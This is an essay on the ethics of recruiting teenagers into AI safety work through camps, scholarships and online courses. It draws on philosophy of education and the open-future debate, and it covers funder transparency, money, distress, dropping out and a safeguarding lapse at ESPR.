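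Millum rejects the strong reading with two examples. A father declines a free baptism for his baby, even though a local sect accepts only people baptised as infants. A mother takes a good job in another city, even though her son's new school has no music lessons. Each parent closes or narrows an option for the child, but neither seems to do anything wrong. The moderate reading is more plausible, but it requires someone to decide which options matter, and Feinberg gives no method for this. *No right to an open future* (2025) concludes that arguing directly from the child's interests and other rights would be clearer.

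Claudia Mills made a different objection in *The child's right to an open future?* (2003), arguing that every upbringing rules out some options because life is short and each choice excludes others. Camporesi (2013), in *Bend it like Beckham!*, summarises and largely agrees with her case. On this view, parents who try to keep every option open give their children a frantic "smorgasbord" of activities, with no time to be idle or to get deeply involved in anything. The philosopher Mianna Lotz replied that this is a fair criticism of competitive parents but not of Feinberg, who accepted that parents inevitably shape a child's habits and loyalties.

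If Mills is right, a camp does nothing wrong merely by making one career more likely. But her argument also gives recruiters a reason for restraint, because she wanted adults to value the child as she is now as well as the adult she may become. An organiser who sees a fifteen-year-old mainly as a future alignment researcher fails to do this. Camporesi, writing about parents who pay for genetic tests of athletic talent, cites Michael Slote's view that it is unfortunate for a child to have a life plan. Slote thought such plans usually came from parental pressure and left emotional scars even on those who succeeded.

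Feinberg tolerated a much larger loss of options than a summer camp is likely to cause. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after eighth grade, at about 14. Feinberg accepted the decision because he thought that two more years of school would make little difference to the children, but that skipping them might be crucial to the sect's survival. In *A Friendly Critique of a Child’s Right to an Open Future*, Bandman (2001) argues that this is inconsistent, since leaving school at 14 makes it much harder to become an engineer or a doctor. He sides with Justice William Douglas, who thought the court should have considered what the pupils wanted.

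A recruiter has far less power over a child than the Amish parents do, but also far less right to decide what she should become. Parents are responsible for a child for many years and have a religion and a way of life to pass on, while a camp instructor is a stranger who spends eleven days with her.

### When teaching becomes indoctrination

Millum argues that changing what a child wants doesn't in itself violate her future rights. An adult's right to run her own life doesn't forbid other people from influencing her preferences, so the same right, held in trust for a child until she grows up, doesn't either. Whether the influence is wrong depends on the method. It would be wrong to hypnotise a man without his consent so that he stopped wanting whisky, but not to show him the evidence that heavy drinking raises the risk of cancer.

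Philosophers of education make a similar distinction between teaching and indoctrination. Ranalli (2022), in *Indoctrination*, divides their theories by content, method and outcome, and others add the teacher's aim. Suppose an instructor tells a class that advanced AI will probably kill everyone:

- On a content theory, he indoctrinates the class if he presents this disputed claim as settled.
- On a method theory, he does so if he gets them to believe it without weighing arguments and evidence, for instance by mocking anyone who doubts it.
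- On an aim theory, he does so if he wants them to go on believing it whatever they learn later.
- On an outcome theory, he does so if they become unable to reconsider it, even if he meant well.

Each theory of indoctrination has difficulties. A course on a disputed subject can be fair, so its content alone reveals little about whether it indoctrinates. Aims are hard to see from outside, and a student's closed mind may become obvious only years later. *The Limits of Indoctrination Talk* (Blog of the APA, 2026) describes philosophers' attempts to find criteria that would separate well-founded accusations from partisan ones. Method is the most useful criterion for a pupil or parent deciding whether to apply, because they can ask about it beforehand.

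The camps and Atlas can defend their methods well, because they teach students to measure their confidence, look for counterarguments and change their minds. Students who have practised these skills are better able to reject what their instructors believe about AI. But instructors who teach reasoning well can still choose which arguments students practise on. If a class spends an afternoon estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe and never estimates how many lives a malaria programme saves, the students may reason carefully and still leave with a lopsided view of what matters. It would be a good sign if organisers were pleased when a student argued well for working on something else.

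### Five tests

The following questions turn these ideas into something a pupil, parent or funder could check:

1. Does the student know who pays, and why? People listen differently to someone they know is recruiting. If an organiser hides the purpose, the student can't make that adjustment.
2. Do people who hold opposing views teach them? An instructor who is worried about extinction may honestly try to present the other side but choose the objections he finds easiest to answer.
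3. Do money, friendship or status depend on agreement? If they do, a student has a reason to agree that has nothing to do with whether the claim is true.
4. Can she undo the choice? This keeps the most plausible part of Feinberg's idea. A teenager may choose badly, so she should still have good options when she finds out.
5. Do her parents know what the programme teaches and hopes for? They know her better than the organisers do, and they will be there when she comes home.

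Parents can be informed without being given control over their child's opinions. Lotz thinks atheist parents shouldn't stop a child who wants to go to a church meeting. Millum reaches the same conclusion by a different argument, that older children can already make some decisions for themselves and their present wishes deserve respect.

Few schools would pass all five tests. Most pupils learn economics from one teacher, and their marks depend on that teacher's approval. The tests are more demanding for a programme designed to influence career choices, especially when a donor has paid for that influence.

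### What donors hoped for and what pupils read

| Programme | Donors | Pupils |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | In 2018 Open Philanthropy hoped it would make pupils more aware of effective altruism | The 2026 home page offers quantitative skills and personal growth, without mentioning AI |
| ESPR | In 2017 Open Philanthropy expected it to point pupils toward problems the funder considered important | In 2021 the camp listed AI safety as one of six subjects |
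| Atlas | Open Philanthropy wanted more people working on global catastrophic risks | Atlas promised freedom from worry about money and prestige, and said it didn't select for shared values |
| Leaf | A grant-maker in the effective altruism movement was its main early funder | A flyer mentions "solving global problems", and the notice for the AI course mentions existential risks |

Although the dates don't all match and Open Philanthropy no longer funds SPARC, the donors' hopes were generally more specific than the descriptions written for pupils. This isn't proof of deception, since organisers may not share a funder's aims. A participant in the discussion of *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* said in 2020 that ESPR wasn't trying to maximise the number of pupils who joined effective altruism. Open Philanthropy also published its reasons, but a sixteen-year-old is unlikely to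 search its grant database before applying to a mathematics camp.

A camp could fix most of this with two sentences on its application page, saying that its main donor hopes some pupils will work on reducing risks from AI and that nobody has to agree or take part in the classes on AI risk. Some pupils might then decide not to apply, but they would have wanted to know this beforehand.

Students for High-Impact Charity avoided the term "effective altruism" partly to reassure parents and teachers. That is a less defensible reason for leaving something out, because it kept the information from the people most likely to object.

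Organisers could also ask whether they would be comfortable with pupils reading their internal discussions. When Shlegeris wrote that younger people might be easier to "convert", several readers objected. He explained that it was a standard marketing term, but one reader replied that marketers use it for a particular action, such as a purchase, and that here it sounded like a change of religion. Another thought such objections would discourage people from doing outreach. The attitude behind the word matters more than the word itself. A third reader said he preferred to give people information that helped them make better decisions by their own standards, which an organiser could say to a pupil without embarrassment.

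### A camp, a scholarship and an online course

Attending a camp such as SPARC or ESPR for eleven days doesn't commit pupils to anything afterwards, and where classes are optional, they can skip the one on AI. The greatest pressure to agree probably comes from friendship. Pupils live together and talk late into the night, and many say afterwards that the people mattered most. A pupil who has never met anyone else who enjoys proofs may find her first friends who understand her there, and she may not want to be the one who finds the AI arguments unconvincing. This can happen even if the instructors are scrupulously fair.

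Instructors can reduce the pressure by disagreeing with each other in front of the pupils. SPARC's guests have included people from finance and payments companies, so pupils meet successful adults who chose other careers. It would be better still to invite a critic such as Timnit Gebru, who thinks the movement distracts from harm that AI already causes.

In its first year, Atlas asked applicants to argue against an essay on AI risk. This is a good exercise, but a student who makes up her own objections may never discover the best ones. Atlas also decided expense claims case by case, so fellows who hadn't spent their money needed its approval long after the summer. That gave them a reason to stay on good terms with the staff, even if the staff never considered anyone's opinions. Atlas could have removed that reason by publishing detailed rules for claims and letting someone outside the programme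 apply them.

A pupil can leave an online course by closing her laptop, and she has fewer friendships at stake than she would at a camp. Leaf also asks parents who can afford it to pay, which gives them a reason to find out what it teaches. Families who pay nothing need the same information. An online course can also bring in an opponent more easily, because a critic who wouldn't fly to a camp might join a video call for an hour. Prizes are harder to get right, because although Non-Trivial's pupils choose their own research problems, one who wants a scholarship may choose whatever she thinks the judges prefer. If Non-Trivial published the winning topics every year, she could see whether she needed to match the judges' preferences.

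### Large sums of money

Offering someone a lot of money is most troubling when it tempts them to accept a danger they would otherwise refuse. A free summer programme isn't very dangerous, so the $50,000 Atlas scholarship was not like a large payment for joining a risky drug trial. Universities often offer teenagers scholarships, and few people object.

The size of the scholarship still matters, because for a family living on $5,000 a year it is worth ten years' income. Parents may feel unable to refuse it, and a fourteen-year-old who dislikes the programme may feel she can't tell them. The $500 reward for nominations also gave teachers and friends a financial interest in recommending the programme.

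Money can also affect what applicants say they believe. About 7,000 people applied in 2022 for roughly 100 scholarships of $50,000, or about $700 per applicant. All of them had to think about AI risk to have a chance. Some will have become sincerely interested, while others will have tried to guess what the selectors wanted to hear, although the request for counterarguments made that harder to guess. Selectors can't easily tell these groups apart, and applicants who have spent hours writing about a problem's importance may not be entirely sure which group they belong to.

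A fairer scheme would judge applicants on problems unrelated to the donor's cause and guarantee the money before the programme began. A fellow who decided on the second day that AI risk was exaggerated could then say so without losing the money. The donor would get fewer recruits who had only pretended to agree, so the change might also help recruitment.

### Distress about human extinction

Leaf's organiser had anecdotal evidence that some pupils felt overwhelmed. Shlegeris, who favoured reaching pupils early, worried about this too. Anna Salamon, one of SPARC's founders, had written about people who became disoriented by thinking about AI risk, and Shlegeris suspected that younger people were more vulnerable. He had also seen the rationality community seriously unsettle some people, who did strange things such as becoming monks, so he hesitated to recommend that young people get too involved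 in it. He didn't have the same concern about effective altruism.

One reader who had attended ESPR at 17 found it incredibly positive but knew others who had pretty negative experiences, mostly because of the rationality side. Nobody in the discussion gave figures for how common either reaction is.

Most teenagers will hear frightening claims about AI whether or not they attend a course. A calm lesson could help, especially if it explains that forecasts differ by decades and that people are working on the problem. The instructors of the earlier school workshops suspected that the workshops had reassured pupils, though two teachers found the material too alarmist.

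For minors, a sense of urgency is more harmful than information. A fifteen-year-old who believes that 2027 may be the last year to make a difference has reason to panic and can do almost nothing about it, whereas an adult could change jobs. Instructors who hold that view should think hard about whether to share it with students this young, and if they do, they should explain why other forecasters expect much more time.

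The setting affects how easily anyone can help a distressed pupil. Staff at a camp may notice that a pupil has stopped eating or sleeping, but she is far from home and everyone around her may be discussing the same fears. A pupil on an online course has her family nearby, but her mentor sees her for an hour and may notice nothing. Both kinds of programme should tell parents beforehand that the course discusses human extinction, and give pupils someone to talk to who has no stake in whether they choose a career in AI safety. A few weeks later, an organiser could ask pupils how they are sleeping as well as what they plan to study.

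### Advice to leave school or university

Ideas about ambition and short AI timelines can make formal education look like a waste of time. SPARC made Evan Chen more willing to all but drop out of high school, and some of Kairos's participants have left university because they felt AI was urgent. Shlegeris feared that early contact with the rationality community might make students less willing to tolerate dull classes, and so harm their grades and university applications.

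Leaving school at 16 is hard to undo. Bandman asked how many Amish pupils who leave school early ever go back, and the same question applies here. Someone who leaves without qualifications also loses options outside AI. It is hard to see what a student would gain by leaving, since she can read papers and work on projects in the evenings and over the summer.

A twenty-year-old may have a job offer, and if advanced AI is forecast to arrive soon, a year's delay could matter a lot. She should first ask whether her university will hold her place. A year's leave would let her do the same work and return if the job disappoints her or advanced AI takes longer than she expected. If the forecast is wrong, she, not her adviser, will bear the consequences. An adviser who works for a recruitment programme should therefore mention leave before she asks.

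### Adults and teenagers at residential camps

In 2017 the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) let a man assist at ESPR, and it later banned him from all its events. According to CFAR's own account, many of its staff had already found him manipulative at times and dismissive of ordinary ethical norms, though they knew of no allegations of abuse. During the camp he invited a student, a minor, to leave early and join him at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert, and he persuaded a staff member to ask the camp director for permission. Other staff stepped in to prevent it, but the student had already decided not to go.

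CFAR didn't invite him to another youth programme, but it didn't yet ban him from its other events. In January 2018 a former partner of his brought allegations of abuse to a panel that CFAR had set up. In April the panel recommended against a ban. It left the allegations out of its report because of privacy concerns, and CFAR's leaders accepted the recommendation without learning of them. They reversed their decision in September, after several people published accounts of his behaviour. CFAR considered these allegations credible and told ESPR's students and their parents about them, a year after the camp. It believed he hadn't harmed any students, and the student he had invited agreed.

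CFAR admitted that it had spent a lot of time improving its teaching and very little vetting volunteers and guests. Nobody had searched online for the man's earlier writings, which might have revealed that several other communities had expelled him. Some staff felt he had manipulated them too. Since these staff taught clear thinking for a living, a camp shouldn't assume that clever, well-meaning instructors will notice a dangerous colleague. CFAR concluded that it had underestimated the value of procedures that work even when someone is manipulating the people who apply them.

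It dissolved the panel, made it easier for staff to veto an invitation, and banned the man permanently. CFAR also announced stricter standards for staff and volunteers. But a new organisation took over ESPR's operations in 2019, so parents can't assume that CFAR's reforms still apply there. One commenter on Shlegeris's post called the episode a terrible track record for outreach to pupils and thought nobody should expand it without strong assurance that organisers had learned from it. That is a reasonable condition. Parents could ask any camp:

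- who checks instructors, volunteers and visiting speakers, and how;
- whether an adult may invite a pupil anywhere or message her privately;
- whom she can complain to outside the instructors' circle of friends;
- how soon the camp would tell parents about a serious concern.

Camps also need to consider the age differences between participants. ESPR accepts students from 16 to 19 and PAIR from 16 to 21, so both can house legal adults and minors together. Atlas lowered its minimum age for applying to 13 in 2023, and school-leavers on a gap year could also apply. Mixed ages can be good for a gifted pupil who is bored by her classmates, but a thirteen-year-old needs closer supervision than a nineteen-year-old would accept. Camps could separate bedrooms by age and set different evening rules. Online programmes avoid these problems, although those with individual mentors still need rules about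 private calls and messages.

### The case for recruiting them anyway

Many institutions recruit the young. Churches teach children their beliefs, armies visit schools, and employers offer internships to new university students. SPARC's own sponsors now include trading firms, which presumably hope to hire some of its pupils. It would be odd to let a trading firm pay for a camp but forbid the camp from mentioning AI safety. These comparisons don't prove that recruiting teenagers is right, but they suggest that recruiters should make clear whom they work for, as a soldier visiting a school usually does by wearing a uniform.

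A participant in the discussion of Shlegeris's post argued that other people's values will influence teenagers anyway, so effective altruists might as well share theirs carefully. Others replied that most teenagers never face such strong and deliberate influence from any one set of ideas, and that effective altruism asks for more of a person's life than most. The strength of the influence does matter. Hand's *Does indoctrination still matter?* also rejects the argument that indoctrination is nothing to worry about because it is unavoidable. Adults can choose whether to give children reasons, even though they can't avoid influencing them.

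Nobody can be neutral about everything. Ebels-Duggan, in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes a dilemma for parents: they seem to need to shape a child's values, yet imposing values on other people seems wrong. She thinks parents may rightly close off some options, such as a life of pure selfishness. On that view, it is easy to defend encouraging a pupil to care about strangers. It is harder to justify telling her which strangers to help and through what career, because decent people disagree about that.

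Some teenagers find these ideas without a recruiter. One commenter had read the rationality community's main essays at 14 and thought they would have had less effect at an older age. In Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, the average age at which people in the field would have liked to hear of effective altruism was 16. This is evidence that early contact can be welcome, but it comes from people who stayed, and someone who regretted a camp would be unlikely to appear in the survey. Camporesi describes how a child's later success can make parents feel that they were right to push her, regardless of any harm. A researcher who is grateful for her career may similarly approve of whatever led to it.

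The strongest reason to tell teenagers about AI risk is that it affects them. If advanced AI is dangerous, a fifteen-year-old has more years to lose than most of the adults deciding what to tell her. She will soon choose subjects and a career in an economy that AI may change. Adults who keep the subject from her are also making a decision for her. Low reports that the material in the school workshops caused very little controversy, even though it included videos of factory farming that she had expected to be confrontational. Teachers can therefore probably discuss serious risks openly with ordinary classes. Unlike a recruitment programme, they have the advantage of not needing anyone to join a particular field.

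### At 15 and at 20

Camporesi draws on the philosopher Tamar Schapiro, who thinks children gain authority over their lives one area at a time. A toddler can decide how to use a spoon long before she can decide where to live. A fifteen-year-old can judge an argument about AI and choose which subjects she enjoys. She is less able to judge how a promise about her career will look in ten years, and she may never have met an informed adult who disagrees with her instructors. If a camp abroad upsets her, she can't easily leave on her own.

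Instructors who teach fifteen-year-olds should therefore explain the risk, compare it with other problems and suggest further reading, but they shouldn't ask for a pledge or a career decision. Among the attractions of teaching pupils, Low listed the impression that the ideas appealed more when someone more senior presented them. That makes the teaching easier, but it is also a reason for caution, because some pupils will be responding to the speaker. A fifteen-year-old's enthusiasm at the end of a course should count for little until they have had time to think about it at home.

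A twenty-year-old can leave a club, complain about it in the student newspaper or take a class with a professor who disagrees with it. Organisers can reasonably ask her to apply for a job or move to another city, and they don't need to tell her parents. They should still tell her honestly who pays them and why. She may find it hard to disagree with the club if it pays her to recruit others or if most of her friends belong to it.

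People don't suddenly become less impressionable at 18. One commenter felt more uneasy about recruiting high school students than undergraduates, but admitted that the line was arbitrary because undergraduates are impressionable too. A first-year undergraduate who has just left home may be lonelier and easier to influence than she was in her last year at school. PAIR may have a 16-year-old and a 21-year-old in the same class. Its instructors would do best to teach that class as they would teach 16-year-olds, and to discuss jobs only in separate conversations with the older students.
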